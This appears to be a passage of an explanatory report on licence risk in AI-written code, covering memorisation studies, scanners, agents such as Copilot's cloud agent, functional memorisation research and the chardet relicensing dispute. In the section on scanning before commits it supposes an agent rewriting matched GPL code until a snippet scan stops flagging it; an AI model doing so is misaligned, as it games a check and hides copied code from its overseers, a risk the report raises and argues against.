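| Yang and colleagues | CodeParrot | None | Six identical lines | 57% of outputs |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4 | Opening line and comment | A score above 0.5 at least once in 50 draws | 61% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Code before the function's body | A long, complex function with similar text and an identical comment | 1.12% of functions |
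| Colombo and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Opening line and comment | An average score above 0.7 | 1.48% of methods |
| Colombo and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | The same and the rest of the class | An average score above 0.7 | 9.73% of methods |

The two studies of GPT-4 models with short prompts roughly agree when compared on a single draw. The first reported 61% over multiple draws, which converts to about 1.9% for one draw, and the second reported 1.48%. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the studies used different thresholds and programming languages.

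All of these prompts except Yang and colleagues' came from existing functions, and LiCoEval's came from widely copied ones. Developers writing something new should see fewer copies than these studies found. However, none of the criteria would count functional memorisation, in which the model reproduces what a function does in code that doesn't resemble the original.

The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the assistants of 2026. Newer models may memorise more because they are larger, or less because their developers have removed duplicates and copyleft files from the training data. The effect of context is more likely to still hold, and it may matter more now that coding agents read many of a project's files before writing.

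## Coding agents and licence scanning in the repository (2025–2026)

By 2026 a developer could hand a whole task to an agent. Copilot's cloud agent takes an issue (a bug report or feature request), creates a branch of the project, edits the files, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes. The developer usually doesn't see the code until the change is finished, when it may be hundreds of lines long. The checks of 2022–2024 worked on single suggestions, either withholding a suggestion or logging it when the developer pressed Tab to accept it. Developers don't accept an agent's code one suggestion at a time, so scanners in the repository do more of the checking.

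### Matches in the session log

GitHub extended code referencing to Copilot coding agent in February 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*, the agent's session log, a record of its steps, highlights any code that matches a public repository and links to the original. But the agent does not support the Block setting, so if a company has chosen to block suggestions that match public code, the agent can still put matching code into a change and only flag it in the log.

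GitHub does not appear to have lifted this limit since. Its *Application card* for its agents repeated the limit in July 2026 and gave similar warnings for Copilot CLI, an agent that runs in the developer's terminal, and for Spark, which builds web applications from a description. The card mentions log entries only for the cloud agent, and GitHub does not list the CLI among the places where references are available.

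| Product | Withholds matches when set to Block | Shows the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestions in the editor | Yes | In a log, if the user allows matches |
| Cloud agent | No | In the session log |
| Copilot CLI | No | Not on GitHub's list |
| Spark (preview) | No | No |

A reviewer normally reads the changed lines in the pull request and has little reason to open the session log. Every commit message from the cloud agent links to the log, so an auditor can trace a line to the session that produced it, even months later. But the log entry isn't updated when the code changes, so if the agent later edits or moves a matching function, the reviewer has to work out whether the matching lines are still in the pull request. A company that chose Block to qualify for GitHub's indemnity should check what its contract says about agents.

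The cloud agent also runs three security checks while it works, for vulnerabilities in the new code, for passwords and keys, and for dependencies with known vulnerabilities, and it tries to fix what they find. None of these checks looks for copied code. GitHub advises customers to take the same precautions as with any material they "did not independently originate", including "IP scanning". In *DevLicOps*, a framework for managing licence risks, Sharma, Wright and colleagues (2025) report that all the large providers make users responsible for scanning.

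### One file, three scanners

Suppose the agent adds a file called `sampling.py` to a company's closed-source product. The file contains only the `thin_events` function from the first section, copied with its comment from a GPL project. It has no header or imports, and the agent hasn't added any dependencies to the product.

**Licence-text scanners** search files for the wording of licences. The best-known open-source ones are ScanCode, FOSSology and Google's licence classifier. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes how ScanCode compares the tokens in a file with an index of more than 32,000 licence texts and variants, using several fallback methods for text that is incomplete or laid out differently. The researchers counted a licence text as present if ScanCode found at least 90% of it. A README line that reads "License: MIT"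 names a licence but falls far below that threshold.

FOSSology combines two methods, which Li and colleagues describe in their review. Its older component, Nomos, looks for short telltale phrases, standardises the text around them and compares it with rules for more than 1,700 licences. These rules are strict, so a small spelling error can cause a licence to be misclassified. The newer component, Monk, measures how similar a text is to known licences, so it tolerates such errors, and users can add a licence by supplying its text. Licences that differ in a single condition can be hard to tell apart this way, because their texts may be nearly the same.

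None of this helps with `sampling.py`. Words like `kept`, `gap` and `sorted` don't form a licence text, so the scanner correctly finds no licence in the file. Someone reading the report could easily mistake the file for the company's own work.

**Dependency scanners** read the files in which a project declares the packages it uses, work out which further packages those need, and look up each one's licence in a database. The agent pasted in a copy of `thin_events` without declaring any package, and `sorted` is part of Python, so the scanner has nothing to look up. If the agent had declared the GPL project as a dependency and called `thin_events` from there, the scanner would have found the GPL and raised an alert.

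Many commercial products rely on this kind of lookup, so they can miss a notice in a code comment. Of the tools Li and colleagues examined, only Black Duck claimed to also scan for licences embedded in the software itself.

**Snippet scanners**, such as those from SCANOSS, FossID and Black Duck, compare the code with an index of open-source code. If a scanner uses winnowing with the settings from the earlier example, ignores only whitespace and has the GPL project in its index, it will report `thin_events` with its comment, because the two together are long enough to guarantee a match. Like Copilot's filter, the scanner could miss a copy without the comment or with new names.

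The third scanner can flag the file because it examines the code itself, while the other two look for statements about the code. But its result depends on which code its index contains. *Drop the Golden Apples* (2025) reports that CENTRIS and OSSFP, two research tools that find copied C and C++ libraries, build their indexes from GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars, the site's measure of popularity. This limit makes the index smaller and reduces false positives. *Effective Construction of Feature Database of Fingerprinting Functions for Code-Clone SCA* (2026) warns that tools with such limits may miss a substantial number of libraries.

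Popularity is a poor guide to where copied code comes from. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, cite earlier work which found that a significant portion of copied files originated in small, lesser-known projects. An index limited to popular repositories leaves out many of those originals, although it may contain later copies.

### How accurate the scanners are

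The clearest independent figure concerns dependency scanning. Jahanshahi and colleagues used World of Code, a research collection that approximates all open-source software, to find identical files in different projects. They treated the project with the earliest commit of a file as its creator and the others as copiers. They then drew 57,341 pairs from those that shared at least ten files and had a high licence risk, and checked whether the copier also imported a package that the creator provided. It did in only 1,396 pairs, or 2.43%. A dependency scan would have missed the connection in the other 97.57%.

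The sample deliberately included extra pairs from rare licence combinations, but this hardly matters because the share was low for every combination, between about 1.4% and 4.3%. A more serious limitation is that the researchers looked for import statements in 11 languages, excluding C, C++ and PHP. Any pairs in those languages would have counted as undetectable, and some dependencies load without import statements that a search would find. The true figure may therefore be higher, though it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. The data runs to March 2024, before coding agents were common, so people presumably did most of the copying.

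The study doesn't measure how well snippet scanners work. World of Code's file matching finds only identical whole files, so it would miss `thin_events` if someone had pasted it into a longer file.

Developers of licence-text scanners often report how many licences their tool recognises. Li and colleagues give counts of 37 for ASLA, an early tool, 112 for Ninka and more than 1,700 for Nomos. These counts measure breadth, but a tool with a rule for every licence can still misread customised wording, which is common.

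Independently measured recall and false-positive rates for the commercial snippet scanners are hard to find. The Software Transparency Foundation's estimate from the previous section counts only matches, so it doesn't show how many copies the scanner missed or how many matches were independent implementations. A customer can roughly estimate both rates by scanning a test project that contains known copies, some verbatim, some with renamed identifiers and some with changed statements, as well as functions its own staff wrote without a model. The share of known copies the scanner detects is its recall for each clone type, and the share of staff-written functions it flags is its false-positive rate.

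False alarms become more of a problem when an agent submits a large change. With the 2% false-positive rate from the first section's example, one original function has a 2% chance of causing a false alarm. If an agent submits 100 original functions at once and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

so nearly nine in ten such changes would need a person to look at them, at an average of two warnings each. A scanner that seemed quiet when it checked one suggestion at a time could hold up almost every pull request, with no change in its accuracy.

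### Moving the scan closer to the code

An audit before release can come months after an agent wrote the code. GitHub License Compliance, which was in public preview by early July 2026, checks dependency licences earlier, in the pull request. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub's new tool helps prevent costly open-source license violations* (2026), when a pull request adds a package, the tool checks the licences of that package and its dependencies against the organisation's policy. If a licence isn't on the approved list, the tool adds an alert to the pull request. The developer can then remove the package, replace it or ask for an exception.

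GitHub's open-source office was an early user. It started with a list of acceptable licences and a mode that shows alerts without blocking anything. After about a month, most alerts concerned packages with unusual, missing or explicitly disallowed licences. Reviewers decide on most requests within a few hours and can approve a licence for the whole organisation or a package for one repository. They typically approve commercial licences only for the teams that bought the software. They also make exceptions for internal packages, which often have no licence information.

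This is a good way to handle packages, and it matters for agents because an agent can add a dependency without asking anyone. But it wouldn't catch `sampling.py`, which would take a snippet scan of the pull request. Open Source For You reported on one attempt to bring snippet scanning to model-written code, a partnership between SCANOSS and the licence compliance company FOSSA.

A scan can also run before the code reaches a pull request. Git, the system that records a project's changes, can run a program called a hook before each commit and refuse the commit if the hook reports a problem. Agents have similar hooks. According to GitHub, developers who build custom agents with the Copilot SDK can run their own checks before or after the agent uses a tool, such as one that writes a file. The SDK also lets an agent call outside services, which could include a snippet scanner. GitHub suggests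 using hooks for content filtering, audit logs and approvals, but doesn't mention licence checks.

Scanning this early is risky because of how the agent might respond to a match. Copilot's cloud agent already tries to fix the security problems that its scans find, but doing the same with a snippet scan could backfire. If an agent is told only that `thin_events` matches GPL code, it might rename the variables and swap a few statements until the alert goes away, leaving the team with a restructured copy that the scan no longer flags. It seems safer to stop and show the match to a person, or at least to save the original match before the agent tries again.

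### Errors in the licence record

Once a scanner finds the right text, it still has to identify the licence, and the records are often incomplete. Jahanshahi and colleagues cite a study of GitHub projects which found that in about half of them, the top-level licence did not reflect all the licences inside. For example, a repository under MIT may contain a folder of GPL files. They also cite cases in which a file's licence changed after someone copied it. The original author may make such a change, but it is probably a violation if the person who copied the file does.

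Jewitt and colleagues note that GitHub's licence detection recognises only 49 licences, compared with more than 1,700 for Nomos. If code referencing relies on the same detection, this limit would explain some of its NOASSERTION entries.

Jahanshahi and colleagues also estimated how often copying between projects creates a licence risk. They compared the licences of the original and the copying project and rated each combination by risk. Copying a file from one MIT project to another causes no problem, but copying one from a GPL project to an MIT project is high risk, as is copying any file from a project without a licence.

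Of about 1.8 billion pairs of projects that shared at least one file, 55% were high risk. Pairs that shared at least ten files are more likely to reflect deliberate copying. There were 212 million of these, and 39.4% were high risk. Both percentages assume the most favourable combination of licences where a project had several. With the least favourable combination, the 39.4% rises to 51%.

Most of this risk comes from missing licences rather than copyleft. The researchers' sample sizes imply that the original project had no licence in about nine out of ten high-risk pairs with at least ten shared files. The number is probably too high, because the study counted only licences in files with "license" in their path or name and missed those in README files or source headers. It also used each project's latest licence, which may differ from the one in force when the files were copied. The 39.4%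 is best read as measuring how often the public record leaves the permission unclear, and an automated check has to work from the same record.

A correct match can therefore return the wrong licence. Suppose a programmer published `thin_events` in 2015 in a GPL project that has 12 stars. In 2019 someone pasted the function, without the header, into an MIT project that now has 4,000 stars. A snippet scanner that covers only repositories with more than 100 stars indexes only the second copy. It correctly matches the agent's file to that copy and reports MIT. The policy check accepts MIT, the developer adds a notice that names the wrong person, and the company ships a GPL function in a closed product. With a fuller index, the log would at least show two conflicting licences, but here it shows only MIT, so a reviewer would see no sign of a problem.

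Another error is to label a work with a licence but leave out the licence text. Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing" and looked for it in AI datasets and models on Hugging Face and in applications on GitHub that use them. They selected chains in which the dataset, the model trained on it and the application were all labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, then used ScanCode to look for the licence text and a copyright notice.

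| Labelled permissive | Number checked | Had both licence text and copyright notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Datasets | 1,015 | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 74.2% |

The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models. Notices also tend to get lost as datasets are used to train models and models are built into applications. Of the models trained on datasets with complete paperwork, 27.59% kept the dataset's notice. Of the applications that used models with complete paperwork, 5.75% kept the model's notice.

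Jewitt and colleagues argue that permission is legally ambiguous when the licence text is missing, because the label names a licence without stating its terms. That may overstate the danger for users, since an owner who labelled a dataset MIT would have some difficulty objecting when people relied on the label. The practical problem is more certain, because the MIT licence requires developers to pass on a copyright notice and most of these datasets and models don't supply one.

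The audit doesn't test whether a dataset's permissive licence labels are correct. A fully documented dataset can still contain GPL code if its makers chose files by repository licence. In the example above, they would take `thin_events` from the 2019 project and record it as MIT. A model trained on the dataset could then reproduce GPL code even though its developers had tried to exclude it, and a search of the training data would return the wrong licence.

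Neither of the two 2026 studies measures how much code of this kind ends up in permissive datasets, but Jahanshahi and colleagues' sample sizes give a rough idea of how much exists. Copying from copyleft to permissive projects accounts for at most 2%, or about 1.6 million, of the 82 million high-risk pairs that shared ten or more files. That is a small share of all copying, but each pair has at least ten identical files, and the estimate leaves out single functions. The researchers also cite earlier work showing that a significant portion of the code used to train language models has no licence.

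### Projects that ban generated code

Some open-source projects avoid these problems by refusing code from models. Open Source Says No, an online catalogue, lists 22 of them and quotes their policies. QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, states on its code provenance page that it declines any contribution "believed to include or derive from AI generated content", and names ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Llama as examples. Veloren, a multiplayer game, forbids committing generated content, which it presumes is "tainted", a word programmers often use for code that may contain someone else's protected work.

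Most of the other bans have no obvious licensing motive, so not all 22 can be counted as evidence of concern about licences. The catalogue quotes no reason from the policies of Servo, a browser engine, or Zig, a programming language, though the full policies may give one. The game engine Fyrox objects to "slop", and a collection of add-ons for Claude introduced its rule because of an influx of pull requests. The search engine Meilisearch bans only external contributions, which fits an aim of sparing reviewers better than a worry about copied code, since a model can reproduce GPL code just as easily for the project's own developers.

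Licence concerns are still a reasonable argument for a ban. An open-source project publishes its code, so the GPL's duties take effect at once, and other projects may build on a copied function before anyone notices it. The project has to rely on the contributor to know where the code came from, but someone who submits a model's output usually can't know. A volunteer project may also have no indemnity and no budget for a commercial scanner.

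Sharma and colleagues instead recommend that companies accept generated code and manage the risk. Before work begins, a company should decide which licences it can accept and in which parts of the product developers may use an assistant, with stricter rules for core modules. Developers should label generated code so that someone can review it separately. The company should also train its staff, which few companies seem to do. In a survey the researchers cite, only 68 of 574 developers had received any formal training in copyright law or the legal side of code models, 16 of them from their employer.

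Indemnities play only a small part in this plan. Sharma and colleagues found the exclusions so broad that most firms should assume they have no protection. Almost every indemnity they read excluded modified code, as GitHub's does, and output that the customer had combined with other companies' products. They also recommend replacing flagged code with the output of a model trained only on permissively licensed code, such as StarCoder. That is sensible, but the permissive label on the training data may be wrong for the reasons above, so the replacement needs a scan too.

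A ban on model-written code depends on contributors' honesty, because no scanner described here can tell whether a model or a person wrote a piece of code. If contributors comply, the ban keeps out restructured copies that a snippet scanner would miss. But it doesn't stop people from copying code themselves, and Jahanshahi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 80% of open-source projects have reused files from other projects. A snippet scan of every contribution can find verbatim copies, whether a model or a person made them, if the original is in the index.

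## Reproductions that keep the logic and change the text (2026)

Judging by their makers' descriptions, matching filters, reference logs and snippet scanners all compare text, so their counts are a poor measure of how often a model keeps a function's logic but rewrites the code. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) report what they consider the first evidence that models do this. They found it for 0.3–3.4% of the functions they selected, compared with 0.3–1.0% for near-verbatim copies.

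The researchers, from Meta and Imperial College London, were mainly worried about companies' confidential logic, such as pricing rules. But text matching would also miss a restructured copy of GPL code, whether or not a court would find that the copy infringes.

### Three conditions

The researchers gave a model the opening line of a function from its training data, with up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and let the model write the rest. They count the original as functionally memorised if the result meets three conditions:

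1. It behaves like the original on at least 80% of the test inputs.
2. Its BLEU score against the original (the measure of shared word sequences that Ippolito and colleagues used) is below 0.75.
3. A reference model that has not trained on the function gets the same prompt, and its version matches the original on fewer than 80% of the inputs.

The second condition excludes copies that a text search would find. The third excludes functions that a competent model could write without having seen them. Suppose a model completes `thin_events`, the function from the first section, with the binary search from `spaced`. The two versions do the same job in different text, so the first two conditions hold. But the opening line strongly hints at the task, and a reference model might well write something equivalent. If it did, the researchers would not count the function as memorised.

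The ideal reference would be a second copy of the model, trained on everything except the function being tested. Retraining a large model for each function would cost far too much, so Meeus and colleagues compared two saved versions of the same model. For OLMo 3, the reference is the version saved before a late stage of training, the target is the version saved after it, and the functions come from the code used in that stage. The researchers tested the 32-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models, as well as StarCoder and CrystalCoder.

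The researchers used a small language model to select the functions. They told it to keep logic that an owner would want to protect, such as a fraud rule, and to discard tutorials, exercises and textbook algorithms. About 7–10% of functions passed. The researchers used 5,000 from each dataset, or fewer for Rust and Go, all between 10 and 50 lines long.

### Running the code

Testing whether two functions behave alike is hard because most real functions can't run on their own. They load other files, call web services or belong to an object that has to exist first. The researchers had a coding agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7, do the testing.

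For each function, the agent reads the original and its source file, then designs ten inputs meant to exercise every branch. It builds stand-ins for whatever is missing, such as a fake database that returns plausible records. It runs the original, the target's version and the reference's version under identical conditions. For each run, it records the returned value, any error, printed text, changed objects, written files and calls to outside services. Two runs match only if their whole records match, apart from small rounding differences. The similarity score is the number of matching inputs divided by the number of inputs on which the original ran.

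A result counts only if the original function runs on at least eight different inputs, and those inputs cover at least 80% of its lines and produce at least two different outcomes. The agent achieved this for about 90% of functions in most datasets and 80% in Rust. Simpler methods failed on most functions. When the researchers ran Python functions alone on inputs from the same model, only 2.2% gave a usable result. Letting the model write the missing set-up code, with one chance to correct it, raised this to 12.8%.

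Scores from Opus 4.7 and from OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.79, so a function near the 80% threshold could fall on either side, depending on which agent scored it.

### What the models reproduced

In one example, the prompt was only the opening line of the function `calculate_commission_rate`, which takes a city and a sales volume. The original covers three Bulgarian cities, Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv, and changes the rate at sales of 500, 1,000 and 10,000. In Varna the rates are 4.5%, 7.5%, 10% and 13%. The target model wrote a function with the same cities, thresholds and Varna rates. The reference model wrote one with flat rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston.

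The original loops through pairs of thresholds and rates, while the target's version stores only the rates and chooses among them with a chain of `if` statements. Its BLEU score was 0.26, far below the threshold, but it behaved like the original on 80% of the inputs. Given an unknown city, for example, the original stops with an error, but the target's version returns zero.

The larger OLMo model functionally memorised 1.0–3.4% of the functions, depending on the dataset. The rate was highest for C and Rust and about half as high for Java and Go. The smaller OLMo model memorised 0.7–2.8%, and StarCoder and CrystalCoder memorised 0.3–0.5%. The last two models are older and weaker, so they may simply have written fewer working functions.

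Text matching missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged for the larger model. This is the clearest measurement so far of what a text-based check misses, although the percentage depends on both thresholds.

In the reverse comparison, 66.9% of the functions that text matching flagged were not functionally equivalent to the original, but many of these would still be genuine copies in a licence check. One original fetches book ratings from Goodreads using an access key written into the code. The target's version is nearly identical but has a variable in place of the key. Its BLEU score is 0.88, yet it matched the original on none of the inputs. The Type 3 variant of `thin_events` would also score zero, because it prints an extra line on every successful call and the test records printed text. An execution test can't replace a text match, because a near-verbatim copy with one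 changed statement can carry the same duties as an exact copy.

### Memory or better programming

The late training stage showed the target these functions, but it also made OLMo better at programming. The larger model's score rose from 37% to 51% between the two versions on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and from 65% to 76% on MBPP, a similar set. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that some functions that only the target could write may therefore reflect its greater skill.

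Nobody could deduce the commission rates for Varna from a function's name, but a stronger model could produce two of the other examples without remembering a particular file. One, in C, works out a credit card's brand from its first digits, which is public knowledge. The other, in Go, uses the "leaky bucket", a textbook method, to limit how often a program accepts requests.

The reference also causes an error in the other direction. Some of the code also appeared in OLMo's earlier training, so the reference may already have memorised it, in which case the third condition removes the function from the count. The net effect of the two errors is unknown.

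Some of the examples also look like the exercises that the selection was supposed to discard. A Rust function searches for MD5 hashes (a kind of checksum) that begin with five zeros, much like a puzzle from the annual programming contest Advent of Code. A Java function decides whether a ticket seller can give everyone change. Many people publish solutions to such exercises, so the target may well have learned the logic from them. In that case, there is no single original whose licence a developer could follow.

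One of the Python datasets, CraneCode, consists of heavily rewritten public code. If a model reproduces a CraneCode function, a perfect search of the training data would lead to the rewritten version, and somebody would still have to find the original code and its licence.

The percentages don't apply directly to ordinary use, because the researchers chose functions with distinctive logic and took the prompts from the training files. Each model also answered only once, always picking the most probable token, so repeated attempts could have revealed more. All the tested models are open. Only the company behind a commercial assistant can run the same experiment on it, because the experiment requires the training data and an earlier version of the model. The larger OLMo model memorised 20–70% more functions than the smaller one, so the rate may be higher in bigger models, but two sizes don't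 establish a trend.

### Cheaper detectors

The agent needed about two minutes per function in Python and just over four in Rust, which is too slow for a check on every suggestion. Meeus and colleagues therefore used 4,510 Python functions from CraneCode to test whether faster methods could predict the execution result. The target's version behaved like the original on 89 of them (1.97%).

They compared four kinds of detector. Text measures count shared words or characters. Structural measures compare syntax trees or the flow of data. Embedding models turn each function into a list of numbers and compare the lists. An LLM judge is a language model that reads both functions and scores their equivalence from 0 to 1. The table gives each kind's recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

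| Detector | Recall | Share of flags that are right (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text measures | 26–29% | 34–37% |
| Structural measures | 27–34% | 35–40% |
| Embedding models | 27–30% | 35–38% |
| LLM judges | 37–68% | 43–58% |

The last column is arithmetic from the study's figures. With a base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

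For the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the researchers' own prompt, *b* is 0.0197, *r* is 0.683 and *f* is 0.01, which gives 58%. The judge finds 61 of the 89 matching functions and wrongly flags about 44 of the other 4,421. The best text measure finds 26 matches and wrongly flags the same number of functions.

These shares would fall in ordinary use, where matches are probably rarer. At a base rate of 0.2%, only about 12% of the judge's flags would be right. With a stricter threshold, set to allow a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the judge still found 49% of the matches. At this threshold and the original base rate, about nine in ten of its flags would be right, though this estimate rests on only four or five false alarms.

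The text measures look better here than they would on restructured copies alone. The 89 matches include near-verbatim copies and functions that the reference model could also write. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best text measure, BLEU, flags about 70 functions, or 1.6% of the total. That is also the share of the target's CraneCode functions with a BLEU score of at least 0.75, so the 26 matches it finds are probably mostly near-verbatim. By definition, a BLEU threshold of 0.75 finds no functionally memorised functions.

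Embeddings are disappointing here, since they are supposed to capture meaning. In the Rust example with the MD5 hashes, the reference model's version looks plausible but failed on every input, while the target model's version passed on all of them. One embedding model scored the two versions 0.92 and 0.93 against the original. Its scores evidently reflected that both were about hashing, but not that one was broken. The researchers' judge prompt, used here with the open model Llama 3.3, scored the reference model's version 0.20 and the target's 1.00.

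The judges are less reliable in other settings. With its best overall prompt, Llama found 60% of the matches in CraneCode but only 26–41% in the other five datasets. The 68% comes from one model with one prompt, and the same model found only 37% with another prompt. A company that relies on a judge would need to test its own combination of model, prompt and programming language.

### Finding the original first

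In all of these detector tests, the researchers knew which training function each output should match, so each test compared just two pieces of code. A deployed check must first find the source of a new suggestion among billions of files, and a restructured copy shares few or no fingerprints with its source.

Embeddings may be more useful for this search than for the final decision. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* uses an embedding model with 300 million parameters to pick the 100 candidates. The researchers trained it on 60-token fragments and the complete snippets they came from. Training moved each fragment's embedding closer to that of its source snippet and away from those of other snippets. Half of the fragments had renamed words, so the model learned to tolerate some renaming.

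The system stores the results in a graph that links similar snippets. A search follows the links to closer and closer neighbours instead of checking every entry, so search time grows with the logarithm of the collection's size. The researchers project that a lookup would take milliseconds among 100 billion snippets, but they tested accuracy on at most 100,000.

For fragments of 7 to 480 tokens, the true source was among the 100 candidates 79% of the time on average. The test left out restructured fragments, so nobody knows how often the search would find their sources. The second stage, the ranking by winnowing fingerprints, would probably make those sources even harder to find, because it ranks matching text above matching logic.

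An LLM judge could replace the second stage, but false alarms would multiply. If the judge compares a suggestion with 100 candidates, and each wrong candidate has an independent 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

The real figure could be higher, because the search picked these candidates for resembling the suggestion. Confirming all 100 by running the code, at two minutes each, would take more than three hours, but GitHub allows at most 20 milliseconds for Copilot's lookup.

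The same researchers also asked three language models to judge, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a fragment came from a given snippet. All three gave the same score for only 44% of 1,262 pairs, although they were within one point of each other for 83%.

CodeGenLink, the web-search tool by Bifolco and colleagues, needs no index, but its similarity filter would probably drop the source of a thoroughly restructured function even if the search found it.

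### Checking whether the model saw the source

Even if the search succeeds and the judge is right that the two functions do the same thing, the suggestion could still be an independent implementation. Meeus and colleagues addressed this with their third condition, but a company using a commercial assistant has no reference model for comparison.

A partial substitute is to test whether the candidate source was in the assistant's training data. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, tested nine methods on eight open code models. The simplest averages the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of a function, on the theory that these are higher for code it was trained on. For each programming language, the researchers collected 1,600 functions from known training collections and 1,600 written after the models' release.

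They measured the chance that a random function from the training collections scores higher than a random new one. Guessing would give 50%. In Python, eight of the nine methods averaged between 51% and 61%. The ninth, ReCaLL, reached 80%. It measures how the probability of a function changes when code the model has never seen is placed before it. But at a 5% false-positive rate, ReCaLL identified only 28% of the training functions.

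Even ReCaLL's result may be inflated. The unseen code it places before each function dates from 2024 or later, as do the unseen functions in the test, so the method may partly recognise recent code rather than unfamiliar code. The simplest method also did best on the two CodeLlama models, although no public document shows that they trained on these functions. They may have, but the scores could also reflect differences between old and new code.

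Editing the training functions weakened most of the methods. On StarCoder2 with 7 billion parameters, automatically renaming variables and replacing about a fifth of the lines lowered the simplest method from 61% to 47% and ReCaLL from 83% to 70%. These drops matter when an index contains only an edited copy of the original. Both methods also need the model's token probabilities, which a commercial assistant may not provide.

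### Near-duplicates in the training data

Repetition makes verbatim copying more likely, and Meeus and colleagues looked at whether it has a similar effect on functional memorisation. For each function, they counted two kinds of near-duplicate in the training data. Textual duplicates share many short token sequences with the function, while semantic duplicates have similar embeddings but little text in common.

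| Python functions that the larger OLMo model | Average textual duplicates | Average semantic duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| reproduced with similar text | 4.8 | 55 |
| reproduced in behaviour only | 0.9 | 83 |
| did not reproduce | 0.2 | 14 |

The commission function fits the pattern, because the training data contains at least three other implementations with very similar logic. A model trained on the same rules in many forms may learn the rules without learning one fixed wording.

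In all five languages, functions with more semantic duplicates were more likely to be functionally reproduced, but the link was fairly weak. A random reproduced function had more semantic duplicates than a random other function only 63–72% of the time. Textual duplicates predicted textual copying much better, at 87–93%. The study can't show that the duplicates caused the reproduction, because code with many variants may simply be easier to write.

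Meeus and colleagues suggest semantic deduplication, which removes training examples with nearly identical embeddings. Ordinary deduplication compares text, so it would leave the variants in place. They didn't train a model on data cleaned this way, so the effect on memorisation and programming ability is unknown. Semantic deduplication would also remove many independent implementations, because they can't be distinguished from copies by their embeddings.

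They tested ways of making a trained model forget. They took 275 Python functions that the larger OLMo model had memorised, 210 of them functionally, and trained it further to avoid reproducing them. To measure the side effects, they combined two programming benchmarks with a test of how closely the model's other output resembled what it wrote before this training. The original model scores 100% on this combined measure, and the reference model, which never went through the late training stage, scores 65%.

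One method only penalised the memorised versions. It could reduce memorisation to the reference model's level, but the model's score then fell to about 75%. The best method also showed the model a preferred alternative for each function, usually written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reduced memorisation meaningfully while keeping the score above 90%. The reduction may be smaller than it looks, because changing a single branch can make an execution test fail while most of the logic remains.

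This treatment works only on functions already identified as memorised. The alternatives also had to behave differently from the originals, producing the same output on at most 20% of the inputs. That requirement suits a company that wants to keep its commission rates private. With a GPL function like `thin_events`, however, the model would learn to answer a request for thinning timestamps with code that does something else.

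## Rewritten projects and the chardet dispute (2026)

A model that completes a function from its opening line can only reproduce code from its training. A coding agent that rewrites a whole project may also have the original among the files it can read and edit. It can then follow the old code file by file without having memorised any of it. Nobody has to search billions of files for the source, because both sides know which project the new code replaces. They disagree about whether the new code is independent of it.

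### A new licence for chardet

chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a piece of text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, having translated it by hand from a Mozilla library written in C. He withdrew from public life online in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained chardet since 2012. The LGPL kept it out of Python's standard library, the modules that come with every installation. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, quotes Blanchard regretting in 2021 that he had no way to change the licence, because the code that chardet was based on was also LGPL.

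According to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), Blanchard released version 6.0.0 on 22 February 2026 and version 7.0.0 on 2 March. Version 7 was a complete rewrite made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and released under the MIT licence. It kept chardet's name and public functions, so programs that used the old version could switch easily. According to the changelog, it is 41 times as fast as version 6 and 96.8% accurate on 2,179 test files, up 2.3 percentage points. The agent's plan for the rewrite is dated 25 February, five days before the release.

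On 4 March Pilgrim objected on the project's GitHub page. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) reproduces his statement and Blanchard's reply. Pilgrim wrote that the LGPL requires modified versions to stay under the LGPL. He argued that calling the release a complete rewrite made no difference because the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code, and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

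Blanchard agreed that he knew the old code well after maintaining it for more than a decade, and that he had not separated the people who knew the original from those writing the replacement, as a traditional clean room would. But he argued that a clean room is meant to produce code that doesn't derive from the original, and that he could show the new code didn't by measuring its similarity to the old code. JPlag, which compares runs of syntactic tokens, found a maximum similarity of 1.29% between version 7.0.0 and the previous release. Other releases were more often 80–93% similar.

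He also said that he had written a design document, started in an empty repository without the old source, and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code, and that he had then reviewed and tested every part of the result.

### The arguments on each side

Pilgrim's case doesn't depend on textual similarity. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would score low on similarity, yet most people would agree that it derived from the original. The Free Software Foundation takes the same view of translations. The workspace was also not completely separate from the old code. Willison noticed in the published plan that Claude had consulted `metadata/charsets.py`, an old file that lists character sets and their properties.

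The agent had probably also seen the rest of the library in training. Blanchard concedes this in *chardet rewrite controversy*, under the heading "Claude already knows chardet". Zoë Kooyman, the Free Software Foundation's executive director, told The Register (*ai can rewrite open source code*, 2026) that there is "nothing 'clean'" about a model that has ingested the code it is supposed to reimplement. Blanchard's instruction to avoid LGPL code is only limited reassurance, because Colombo and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 Turbo not to copy had little effect.

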